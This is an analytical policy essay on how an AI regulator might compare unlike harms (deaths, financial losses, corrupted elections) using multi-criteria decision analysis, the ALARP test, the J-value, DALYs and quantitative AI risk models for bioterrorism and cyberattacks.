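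This reply is right that the regulator can't avoid the trade. But one choice shows only a limit on the rate, in this case $10 million or more, and a choice made by coin toss would show nothing about the regulator's values. A choice also doesn't show that the rate behind it was correct.

A better version of the reply concerns a series of choices. Suppose a regulator thinks that neither the biological nor the election safeguard is better, and lets the developer replace the first with the second. A year later, it lets the developer switch back, but to a version of the biological safeguard that prevents only 4.9 expected deaths and still costs $40 million. If such a small difference doesn't make the election safeguard better, both switches were permissible, yet the public has ended up with a worse safeguard than it started with. A regulator that used a fixed exchange rate between the two harms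 would not have allowed both switches.

Broome answers that a choice also rules out later options. When the regulator preferred the election safeguard to the original biological one, it also rejected every weaker biological safeguard, and it should not accept one unless it is ready to disown its earlier decision. Chang similarly thinks that people who commit to one of two options on a par give themselves a new reason to stick with it. Public authorities commonly do this by following precedent.

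A regulator can weigh harms by following precedent, but its decisions gradually produce the exchange rate it hoped to avoid. If it chooses saving five lives over saving $50 million, it values a life at $10 million or more. If it later chooses saving $50 million over saving two lives, it values a life at $25 million or less. Each further consistent decision can narrow this range, possibly without anyone discussing whether the resulting figure is sensible.

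### Multi-criteria decision analysis

A regulator could instead discuss the trade-offs before it decides. Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for comparing options that do well on different criteria. The British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) describes a simple version.

The regulator first brings together experts and people with a stake in the decision to agree on criteria that should cover every difference between the options that matters to them. For the three safeguards, the criteria could be financial loss removed, deaths prevented, and the reduction in the chance of a corrupted election. Cost can be left out because it is the same for all three.

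Next, the panel scores each option on each criterion. The best option gets 100, the worst gets 0, and the rest fall in between. Each safeguard here scores 100 on its own criterion and 0 on the other two.

The panel can now check whether any option dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The test uses no weights, so people with very different values can accept the result. If the developer could also spend $40 million on a second cyber safeguard that removed only $30 million of expected loss, everyone could agree to drop it. But none of the original three options dominates another, because each is best on some criterion. In the British guidance's example of four options for supporting manufacturing, dominance eliminates only one.

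To go further, the panel has to set weights. It should base each weight on the swing, meaning the difference between the worst and best options on that criterion. The guidance warns against asking how important each criterion is in general. Safety is very important in a car, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, it should have little influence on which one a family buys. The panel should therefore ask whether preventing five deaths matters more than preventing $50 million of losses, rather than whether deaths matter more than money. If the biological safeguard prevented only 0.05 expected deaths, deaths should get far less weight, even though nobody would care any less about them.

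The panel gives the most valuable swing a weight of 100 and judges the others against it. Suppose one panel gives 100 to the five deaths, 60 to the half-point reduction in election risk and 40 to the $50 million. Dividing each weight by their sum, 200, turns them into shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. An option's total is then:

total = (share₁ × score₁) + (share₂ × score₂) + (share₃ × score₃)

Suppose a second panel agrees about the money but reverses the weights for deaths and elections.

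| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on removing $50 million of expected loss | 20% | 20% |
| Weight on preventing five deaths | 50% | 30% |
| Weight on cutting election risk by half a point | 30% | 50% |
| Total for the cyber safeguard | 20 | 20 |
| Total for the biological safeguard | **50** | 30 |
| Total for the election safeguard | 30 | **50** |
| Implied value of a death | $25 million | $15 million |
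| Implied value of a corrupted election | $15 billion | $25 billion |

The first panel would buy the biological safeguard and the second would buy the election safeguard. The last two rows follow from the weights, although neither panel put a price on anything. The first panel treated five deaths as 2.5 times as bad as losing $50 million, which makes them equivalent to a loss of $125 million, or $25 million per death.

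### Testing the weights

The last step is to change the weights and scores to see whether the winner changes. In the British manufacturing example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight on one criterion from 50% to 60%, and trimming two others by five points each, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. (The guidance also gives C two different scores on the first criterion, 40 in one table and 80 in later ones. With 40, A would win under both sets of weights.)

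Testing can also show which disagreements don't matter. Both panels rank the cyber safeguard last. It would come first only if a death counted for less than $10 million and a corrupted election for less than $10 billion.

Panels that disagree on weights may still choose the same option. Suppose the developer could spend its $40 million on better protection against theft of its model, and this cut all three probabilities by 30%. It would remove $30 million of expected loss, three expected deaths and 0.3 points of election risk. Each of these is 60% of what the safeguard specialised for that harm achieves, so the new safeguard scores 60 on every criterion and 60 in total, whatever the weights. Both panels would choose it. A specialised safeguard could beat it only if a panel put more than 60% of the weight on one kind of harm. Regulators who can't agree on how much weight to give election harm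 should therefore look for safeguards against the common causes discussed earlier.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's work on parity suggests a way to handle the disagreements that remain. According to Andersson and Hsieh, he defines one thing as better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and two things as on a par if reason permits people to prefer either. If both panels' weights and all those between them are reasonable, the biological safeguard is better than the cyber safeguard but on a par with the election safeguard. A small improvement to the biological safeguard wouldn't change this. Preventing 5.1 expected deaths would raise its total under the second panel's weights only from 30 to 30.6, and it would have to prevent more than 8.3 to overtake the election safeguard.

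This seems a better use of the method than pressing a panel to agree on one set of weights. The regulator still has to choose between the two safeguards some other way, such as by a vote, but it knows this is the only choice it has to make that way.

Adding up weighted scores also requires what decision analysts call mutual preferential independence, meaning that how people trade off any two criteria doesn't depend on how the options score on the rest. A panel might violate this if it thought a trustworthy election mattered much more in a country that had just suffered mass deaths and needed people to follow public health orders. The value of protecting elections would then depend on how well the country was protected against biological events, so no fixed weight could express it.

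### Limiting how far one harm can offset another

Weighted sums are compensatory, meaning a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. If a panel gave deaths a low enough weight, it could accept any number of them in return for enough money. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) mentions two remedies: a panel can set a minimum for each criterion and discard any option that falls short, or it can use an outranking method.

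Outranking methods compare options in pairs. One family of these methods is ELECTRE, which the French researcher Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. In a simple version, one option outranks another if it passes two tests. First, the criteria on which it is at least as good must carry at least a set share of the total weight, say 70%. Second, the option must not be worse on any criterion by more than a set amount, called a veto. The panel states each veto in that criterion's own unit, so setting a veto doesn't require converting between units.

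Suppose both panels add a veto, so that a safeguard cannot outrank another that prevents over three more deaths. With the first panel's weights, the biological safeguard outranks the election safeguard because it is better on deaths and ties on financial loss, and those two criteria carry 70% of the weight. With the second panel's weights, the criteria on which the election safeguard is at least as good also carry 70%, but it prevents five fewer deaths, so the veto blocks it. The biological safeguard reaches only 50%, so it doesn't outrank the election safeguard either, and the second panel, which cared most about elections, no longer has a winner.

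Someone who believes that some harms are incomparable would think it right to leave the pair unranked, but that is less useful to an official who has to spend the money. The veto also takes effect abruptly, so elections can outweigh 2.9 deaths but not 3.1. The Government Analysis Function points out that outranking only puts options in order and doesn't measure how much better one is than another. A regulator therefore couldn't use it to set a charge.

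### A test on drugs

The best-known attempt to combine unlike harms this way is *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010), in which experts scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime, environmental damage and economic cost. These harms are about as varied as those from AI. The experts gave 46% of the weight to harm to users and 54% to harm to others. Alcohol ranked as the most harmful drug, with 72 points out of 100, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Tobacco scored 26.

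Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) criticized the whole exercise in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*. They found that the study had mostly measured harm to users per person but harm to others nationwide, then added the two. As a result, tobacco scored only about a third more than GHB, a sedative, although Britain had 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users.

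They also doubted that anyone should add the criteria up. A substance that was highly addictive but otherwise harmless would be no more worrying than water, and a deadly substance that nobody wanted to take, like arsenic, would not be a drug problem. A drug that is both deadly and addictive is a serious threat because the addiction keeps people taking it. A weighted sum misses this interaction. The same applies to AI, where a model that can design pathogens is much more dangerous if thieves can easily copy it, but easy theft hardly matters if the model can do little harm. This is a reason to multiply some factors before adding anything, as Mehta's Compute-at-Risk does.

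Their broadest objection was that governments choose between policies, not between drugs. Alcohol may do the most harm, but banning it would not eliminate that harm and would create new harm from smuggling. A ranking of AI models by harmfulness would face the same objection, but the comparison of safeguards does not, because each score describes what would change if the developer bought that safeguard.

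In his reply to Caulkins and colleagues, Nutt defended a 2007 ranking of drugs, saying that it "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2011). He added that every legal classification of drugs already reduces their harms to a single scale. This second point is strong, because a government that puts heroin in a stricter class than cannabis has compared unlike harms, usually without publishing any weights.

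Researchers have since repeated the study in the European Union, Australia, New Zealand, the United States and Canada. In the American version, Broman and colleagues (2026) brought together 17 experts, who put fentanyl first with 90 points and alcohol fifth with 73. Changing the weights made little difference. Fentanyl stayed first even when the researchers gave no weight to deaths from a single use. The American and British scores correlated at 0.87 for the drugs both studies covered.

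Broman and colleagues take such agreement as evidence that the findings are valid. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the panels used nearly the same criteria and Phillips, who co-wrote the British study, ran both the American and Canadian meetings.

The Canadian study shows that the choice of what to measure can matter more than the weights. In *Drug harms in Canada*, Crépault, Russell and colleagues (2026) responded to Caulkins and colleagues by scoring every harm across the whole population. Alcohol again came first, with 79 points, but tobacco rose to second, with 45. When the Australian researchers adjusted their results for the number of users, cigarettes moved from fifth place to second. A panel on AI would likewise have to decide early whether to score the damage from a typical cyberattack or from a year of cyberattacks.

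### Does the method avoid a common scale?

Multi-criteria analysis builds a common scale. Broman and colleagues say that their weighting produced a single unit of harm, and that the weights are "exclusively a matter of judgment". The panels in the safeguards example also built a common scale when they implicitly valued a death at $25 million or $15 million. Only dominance completely avoids exchange rates between harms, and it left all three safeguards unranked. Outranking uses vetoes to limit these exchange rates but still needs weights.

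When a regulator publishes its weights, other people can see how it compared the harms and object. A critic can calculate the loss the regulator assigned to a corrupted election, argue that $15 billion is too low, and check whether a higher figure would change the decision. If the regulator picks a safeguard without explanation, the critic can infer at most a limit on the rate at which it trades one harm against another.

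Publishing the weights does not make them legitimate. Caulkins and colleagues ask why scientists' values should stand in for the electorate's. Broman and colleagues partly agree, and suggest consulting the public, since police officers, politicians and drug users might all weigh the harms differently. For AI, many of the available experts would probably work for developers, and a small change in the weights could save their employers a lot of money.

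Caulkins and colleagues would prefer to give officials a table with a row for each option and a column for each kind of harm, and no total. This is enough for three safeguards, because anyone can compare $50 million, five deaths and half a percentage point without help. With 30 safeguards and 16 kinds of harm, officials would struggle to use the table consistently, and weights would help them find the few options worth debating. The British government gives weighting roughly this role. When public money is at stake, its 2024 guidance lets officials use multi-criteria analysis to narrow a long list, but requires cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the final choice.

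Building the method into a permanent rule would be much harder. The weights of 50%, 30% and 20% apply only to swings of five deaths, half a point of election risk and $50 million. If another developer's biological safeguard prevented 50 deaths, the panel would have to meet again to set new weights. To cover every developer, the regulator would need fixed weights and fixed reference points, such as a scale for deaths from zero to 10,000 a year. It would then have set a standing dollar price for a death and for a corrupted election, and could charge developers those prices.

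## When has a developer spent enough on safeguards?

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a test that can often be applied with only a rough monetary value for a death. Engineers call the result ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after the side of an unsupported underground road collapsed and killed a miner. The Coal Board argued that shoring up every road in every mine would cost too much. The court accepted that cost mattered, but said the Board had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. The Board could leave out a safeguard only if it showed a "gross disproportion" between them, meaning that the risk was insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Board lost because it had not shown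 this.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains in *ALARP "at a glance"* that an employer must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, which is a stricter test than an ordinary balancing of costs and benefits. An employer obviously need not spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but obviously must spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. HSE admits that most real decisions are less obvious, partly because risk and sacrifice are usually measured in different units.

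### Three regions of risk

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) set out HSE's wider approach. It took a framework first written for nuclear power stations and extended it to all industries. The framework divides risks into three regions. A yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A yearly chance below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". The legal duty still applies there, but inspectors will not usually press for further reductions. Risks between these levels are tolerable only if they are ALARP.

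These limits apply to the chance that a particular person dies, which makes them a poor fit for AI. The invented developer's biological event has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people, which is ten expected deaths a year. If the victims could be anyone in a country of 340 million people, each person's annual chance of dying is about 3 in 100 million. That is far below one in a million, so the risk counts as broadly acceptable under these limits.

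HSE would not stop at individual risk, because it also considers the scale of an accident and public concern about it. But the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the British government commissioned, proposed in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that regulators treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless they have strong and compelling reasons not to. An AI regulator that copied this rule and looked only at individual risk might require nothing of the developer.

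### The arithmetic of gross disproportion

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft, turns the court's words into a formula. A safeguard is not worth requiring if:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

A factor of 1 gives ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A factor of 3 means the company must buy the safeguard unless it costs more than three times what it is worth. The courts have never said what the factor should be, and HSE has no general method for calculating it. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The Taskforce describes current nuclear practice as a factor of 10 at the top of the tolerable region and 1 at the bottom.

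The developer's biological safeguard costs $40 million a year and prevents five expected deaths, or $8 million per death. Whether the developer must buy it depends on both the factor and the value of a death:

| Value of a death | Benefit | Cost ÷ benefit | Required at a factor of 1? | At 3? | At 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5 million | 8 | No | No | Yes |
| $5 million | $25 million | 1.6 | No | Yes | Yes |
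| $10 million | $50 million | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $20 million | $100 million | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At a factor of 10, people who disagree twentyfold about the value of a death can still agree that the developer must buy the safeguard, as long as they all count a death as a loss of at least $800,000.

The same reasoning helps with elections, where the exchange rate is much more doubtful. The election safeguard costs $40 million and cuts the chance of a corrupted election by half a percentage point. At a factor of 1, the developer must buy it only if a corrupted national election is at least as bad as losing $8 billion. At a factor of 10, the threshold falls to $800 million. Few people would put the harm lower than that, so a regulator could require the safeguard without settling on an exact number.

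Even a large factor does not remove the exchange rate between deaths and dollars, though. Valuing a death at $1 million with a factor of 10 leads to the same decisions as valuing it at $10 million with a factor of 1, because only the product matters. The table looks reassuring because this safeguard is fairly cheap. If it cost $400 million, a factor of 10 would require it only if a death counted for at least $8 million, and people would again have to argue about how to value a death. The test can therefore settle easy cases without much agreement about values, but not close ones.

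Choosing the factor also means judging how serious the risk is. The biological event would get a factor of 1 or 2 based on each person's chance of death, but 10 based on the number of people it could kill. HSE wants companies to consider both, but has no formula for combining them.

### Good practice instead of calculation

Most British employers never do this arithmetic. In the great majority of cases, HSE compares a company's precautions with "good practice", meaning standards it has recognised as satisfying the law. It settles these standards in discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) lists official codes, technical standards and well-established industry habits among the sources. A company that uses a different method must show that the method is at least as safe.

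An inspector can apply good practice without putting costs and harms on a common scale, because someone has already weighed the cost against the risk. Similarly, an AI regulator could require developers to protect their models' weights to a recognised security standard without putting a value on each cyberattack and death the standard might prevent.

A standard for AI safeguards is hard to find. HSE calls it a fallacy to think a practice becomes compulsory just because a few careful companies have adopted it. For a new technology, there may be no relevant good practice, and the company then has to follow whatever partly applies and go back to comparing the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. AI developers share some practices, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, but these may still be inadequate. If developers supply most of the expertise, a regulator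 could end up approving whatever they already do.

Nuclear power has had the opposite problem. According to the Taskforce, each new plant design can raise what inspectors regard as good practice, even when the risk has not changed. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a reactor with its spent fuel pool on an upper deck, some inspectors objected because Sizewell B, a fundamentally different design, had a 30-centimetre limit on lifts. One alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. The regulator accepted the original design after much delay and expense.

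Numerical targets can become stricter in the same way. To turn the one-in-a-million level into a radiation dose, the nuclear regulator assumed a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, the unit of dose, and got 0.02 millisieverts a year. A transatlantic flight gives a passenger four times as much. The regulator meant its inspectors to stop pushing for lower doses at that figure, but the Taskforce found that companies and inspectors both treated it as a target.

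### One safeguard at a time

An employer applies the ALARP test to each possible safeguard, and the result can depend on the order in which it considers them. Suppose a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million and uses a factor of 3, so a safeguard may cost up to $30 million per expected death prevented. A developer has two ways to halve the chance of a biological event. Filtering its training data costs $40 million, and monitoring its users costs $100 million.

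If the developer considers the filter first, the filter passes because it prevents five deaths at $8 million each. Monitoring then fails because it would prevent only half of the remaining five, at $40 million each. If the developer considers monitoring first, monitoring passes because it prevents five deaths at $20 million each, and the filter also passes because it prevents 2.5 more at $16 million each. The developer spends $40 million in the first case and $140 million in the second.

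*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for major industrial hazards, partly addresses this by having companies compare every option and every combination against the same starting point. On that basis, the two safeguards together prevent 7.5 deaths for $140 million, or about $18.7 million per death prevented, so the pair passes. This average hides the cost of adding monitoring to the filter, which is $40 million per death prevented. The regulator still has to decide whether to judge the average cost or the cost of the last safeguard added.

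ALARP also provides no way to decide which harm to deal with first. If a death is valued at $10 million and a corrupted election at $10 billion, all three of the original safeguards pass at any factor of 1 or more, and the developer must spend $120 million. A developer with only $40 million gets no guidance on which to buy. (British regulators do not treat a company's inability to pay as a reason to leave a safeguard out.) The regulator could rank the safeguards by cost divided by benefit, but it would then need the precise exchange rates that a large factor was supposed to make unnecessary.

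No one has to assess the total risk, either. The Taskforce points out that each nuclear company must reduce only the risks it controls, and that delaying safety improvements at a dockyard could make submarines at sea more dangerous. It proposes that one body oversee the risks as a whole. Similarly, fifty AI developers could each prove that their risks were ALARP while the combined chance of catastrophe kept rising.

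### When nobody knows the probability

The calculation so far takes the 1-in-10,000 chance of a biological event as known. The cost per death changes in proportion if that estimate is wrong:

| Chance of the event per year | Expected deaths the safeguard prevents | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | $800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | $8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | $80 million |
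| 1 in 1 million | 0.05 | $800 million |

If a death is valued at $10 million and the factor is 10, the developer may refuse the safeguard once it costs more than $100 million per death prevented. It would have to buy the safeguard if the chance were 1 in 100,000, but not if it were 1 in a million. A regulator can't yet tell which probability is right, and the developer has a financial reason to prefer the lower one.

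The developer bears the burden of proving gross disproportion, so a regulator can reject a convenient guess. HSE tells companies to vary their assumptions, especially when arguing that a safeguard is not reasonably practicable, and does not let them rely on a cost-benefit calculation alone. Where an accident could be very severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering practice than to arguments about the probability of failure.

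That is sensible for a chemical plant, where engineers know a lot about valves and tanks, but they don't yet have comparable practice for a danger such as losing control of an AI system. Under the same legal test, a strict regulator could make developers buy every safeguard that might conceivably help, because nobody could prove it disproportionate, while a lenient one could accept the developer's number.

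### Is gross disproportion the right test?

Economists object to any factor above 1. In *ALARP—What does it really mean?*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) explain that ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects a safety measure that costs more than it is worth, while gross disproportion can require it. At $10 million per death and a factor of 10, the rule could make a developer spend $90 million to save one life when the same money would have saved several elsewhere.

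But a developer that refuses a safeguard usually keeps the savings while other people bear the risk, and it knows more than the regulator about both. A factor above 1 allows for costs the developer has exaggerated and dangers it has missed. This seems a good reason for a factor of 2 or 3. A factor of 10 is harder to defend unless the probability is very uncertain or the accident would be hard to contain.

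The law is uncertain. In a 2011 Supreme Court case, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, and lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. The Taskforce wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is "proportionate", which would include whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) notes that the law firm Burges Salmon had proposed a substantively identical test. The clause about desirable activities would matter a great deal for AI, because almost any developer could argue that a costly safeguard would delay a useful model.

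In March 2026 the UK government promised something milder. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) says the government will define gross disproportion in law for the nuclear industry while maintaining the level of protection. Its summary of the test has the cost and the benefit the wrong way round. In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that new definitions of risk were among the clarifications more than 90 days late. HSE is also revising its guidance for inspectors, but does not intend to change the principles behind the three regions (HSE, 2025).

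The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping a similar rule, "as low as reasonably achievable", after 50 years. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), a radiation health physicist says that the rule was a fair idea but in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures, and that people disagree about what "reasonable" means.

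The European Commission once challenged ALARP as too lenient. It took Britain to the European Court of Justice, arguing that EU law made employers responsible for their workers' safety with only narrow exceptions, and that "so far as is reasonably practicable" excused them too easily. In 2007 the court dismissed the case, holding that the directive did not require employers to be liable without fault and that the Commission had not proved that the British wording broke EU law. ALARP therefore remained lawful, but the court did not rule that gross disproportion was the right standard.

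### The J-value

Philip Thomas, a British engineer, and his colleagues proposed a different way to decide how much safety is enough. Their J-value (J for "judgement") starts from the idea that people want both longer lives and more income. A safety measure lengthens average life expectancy but costs money, and at some price the gain and the loss cancel out. The J-value is:

J = actual cost ÷ the highest cost that leaves people no worse off

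A measure with a J of 1 or less is worth its cost, and one with a J of 5 costs five times the acceptable maximum. That maximum depends on average income, the life expectancy gained, and how willing people are to give up income for safety. Suppose it is $200,000 per year of life gained. If the biological event killed people with an average of 40 years left to live, the maximum would be $8 million per death prevented, and the developer's safeguard would have a J of 1. If the victims had 20 years left, J would be 2.

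This method makes the reasoning easier to check than a disproportion factor picked by rule of thumb, and it can show that a decision that seemed cautious was hard to justify. When Thomas and his colleagues applied it to the Fukushima nuclear accident, they found it hard to justify relocating people, because the radiation would have shortened their lives by so little. But the method converts safety into income, so it needs an exchange rate as much as ALARP does. It also needs a probability, and it can't measure the harm from a corrupted election that shortens no one's life.

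### Using ALARP for AI

AI safety researchers have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's AI Security Institute has promoted the idea for the most capable models. In the nuclear industry, a safety case must show that risks are ALARP, so ALARP is a natural candidate for AI safety cases too.

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") would add little if a developer could show that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon. Once a model can help, the developer has to defend its safeguards. Under ALARP, it would also have to list the safeguards it rejected and show why the cost of each was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This record would be useful because it would expose a developer that skipped a $40 million safeguard only because of its price.

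The most serious objection is that a risk can be ALARP and still be enormous. If nobody knew an affordable way to control a very capable system, the developer could adopt every practicable safeguard and leave most of the danger in place. The EU's AI Act sets a stricter standard for systems it classes as high-risk, requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", but a provider could meet that standard and still leave an enormous risk if no feasible measure is good enough.

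The British framework fills this gap with an unacceptable region. A company normally can't run a risk in that region, however much it has spent on reducing it. An AI regulator that adopted ALARP without an upper limit would adopt only the more lenient half of the system. The limit would also have to cover events that kill many people at once, because limits on the risk to any one person would allow the invented developer's biological event.

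Delay would also cause arguments, because the sacrifice in *Edwards* includes time as well as money. Suppose a developer would lose $2 billion by holding back a model for a month of extra testing. At $10 million per death and a factor of 10, a regulator could insist on the delay only if it expected the testing to prevent at least 20 deaths. The number would be higher if the regulator also counted the benefits the public would miss during that month, and the developer would probably be the one estimating those benefits.

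## Would counting deaths or healthy years lost solve the problem?

Taxes, weighted scores and the ALARP test all end up putting a dollar value on a death. A regulator could try to avoid this by measuring harm in deaths or healthy years lost instead of dollars. Health agencies have done so for decades, and at least one recent model of AI risk does too.

### Expected deaths and micromorts

An event's expected deaths are the number of people it would kill multiplied by its annual probability. For the invented developer's biological event, that is ten a year. If the developer's medical software also killed an average of three patients a year, the total would be 13. The regulator could add the two figures without knowing how the risks were correlated, because correlation doesn't change the expected total.

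Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, proposed measuring the risk to one person in micromorts. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. HSE calls a risk of one micromort a year broadly acceptable, and its usual limit for members of the public is 100 a year. A person can add the micromorts from driving, surgery and skiing, as long as each risk is small.

Suppose ten expected deaths a year are spread evenly over 100 million people. Each person's annual risk is then one in ten million, or 0.1 micromort. Like the FAA's expected casualties, this figure is the same whether ten people die in separate accidents every year or 100,000 die together in one year out of 10,000. A government might reasonably fear the disaster more, and some safety rules give large disasters extra weight.

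Micromorts are better at showing who bears a risk. If all ten deaths occurred among 10,000 people living near a laboratory, each would face 1,000 micromorts a year, ten times HSE's limit for the public. The national average would still be 0.1.

### Disability-adjusted life years

A count of deaths treats a child and a 90-year-old alike and ignores everyone who survives with an injury. Health researchers therefore often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which represents one lost year of healthy life:

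DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a disability × disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. Suppose a chemical attack kills 100 people who would each have lived another 40 years, and disables 1,000 others for ten years with a weight of 0.2. The deaths account for 4,000 DALYs and the disabilities for 2,000, for a total of 6,000. Suppose also that a cyberattack on hospitals kills 120 elderly patients who would each have lived another ten years. The hospital attack kills more people but causes only 1,200 DALYs, a fifth as many as the chemical attack.

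The weights come from surveys. In the 1990s, researchers asked panels of health professionals to make trade-offs, such as how many cases of blindness they would have to prevent to do as much good as saving a given number of lives. For its 2010 edition, the Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of DALY estimates, instead asked roughly 30,000 members of the public to read short descriptions of two people and say which one was healthier. When nearly everyone gave the same answer, the researchers placed the two conditions far apart on the scale. These comparisons could show only the order and spacing of the conditions, so the researchers fixed the ends of the scale with further questions about preventing illness and preventing deaths.

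Changing the method greatly altered some weights. The weight for blindness, for example, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2. If the victims of the chemical attack were blinded, the old weight would raise the total from 6,000 DALYs to 10,000.

The early versions also discounted future years by 3% a year and gave extra weight to young adulthood, so a year of life at 25 counted about twice as much as one at 70. The 2010 edition dropped both adjustments because its researchers wanted to measure lost health rather than its social value. Discounting would have cut the chemical attack's total from 6,000 DALYs to about 4,060. Dropping it also gave deaths in childhood more relative weight. The death of a baby who would have lived 80 years now counts 60% more than the death of an adult with 50 years left, compared with about 17% more under discounting without the age weights.

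An AI regulator would have to make the same choice about harm that might come late. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death 50 years from now counts less than a quarter as much as a death today.

Most ethical objections to DALYs concern whose lives count for less. Suppose a regulator credits each safeguard with the healthy years it saves. A safeguard that lets 100 people live 40 more years each gets credit for 4,000 healthy years, but only 3,200 if those people already have a disability with a weight of 0.2. Disabled people have good reason to object to that. The regulator could count everyone's extra years in full, but it would then be applying disability weights when a safeguard prevents injuries and ignoring them when it prevents deaths.

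Counting healthy years lost also gives less weight to the deaths of older people, though some philosophers think it fair to favour those who have had less of a life. Adding up small harms is harder to defend. At a disability weight of 0.004, a year of mild illness for 10,000 people counts the same as one death that takes away 40 healthy years. Many people would not accept a death to prevent mild illness, however many people were spared. Counting expected deaths avoids the objections about disability and minor illness, but only by ignoring all non-fatal injury and illness.

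### What AI risk models count

One of the most detailed models that measure harm in deaths comes from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers attacks in which individuals or very small groups release a virus to start an epidemic. It estimates how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often a release would start an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

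He compares a baseline with a scenario in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The scenario assumes no new safeguards.

| | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus and avoid being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths if an epidemic occurs | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
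| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% range for expected deaths | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model. Their median estimates rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000.

The headline figures of 2,000 deaths, and 14,000 in the AI scenario, appear to be medians from Righetti's simulations. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths, and the same calculation for the AI scenario gives about 26,000. Medians are lower than averages when a few outcomes are very large. A regulator who wants a total generally can't get it by adding medians. Suppose two independent risks each have a 40% chance of killing ten people and otherwise kill nobody. Each has a median of zero deaths, but the median for both together is ten.

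The average also depends heavily on the worst epidemics. Most of the sources Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people cuts this to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

Other researchers estimate only a probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI acquired certain capabilities. Most of the experts expected those capabilities between 2030 and 2040, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match a group of top virologists on a troubleshooting test.

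Models of cyberattacks mostly measure harm in dollars. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine such models at SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation. They chose dollars for simplicity, but acknowledged that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm and even deaths. Two of the nine models cover attacks on critical infrastructure, where deaths are most likely.

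Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. If 100 groups each made 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeeded, and each success did $1 million of damage, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. If AI doubled both the attempts and the success rate, the expected loss would rise to $400 million a year.

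Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these numbers for one type of ransomware attack. For the other models, the researchers had a language model simulate five experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine models. In the ransomware model, the human experts predicted a much larger increase than the language model did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

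SaferAI's method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), lets the unit of loss vary by domain instead of requiring dollars throughout. Murray and colleagues intend it for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not for gradual effects such as disruption to jobs. They warn that it probably understates risks with rare, enormous losses.

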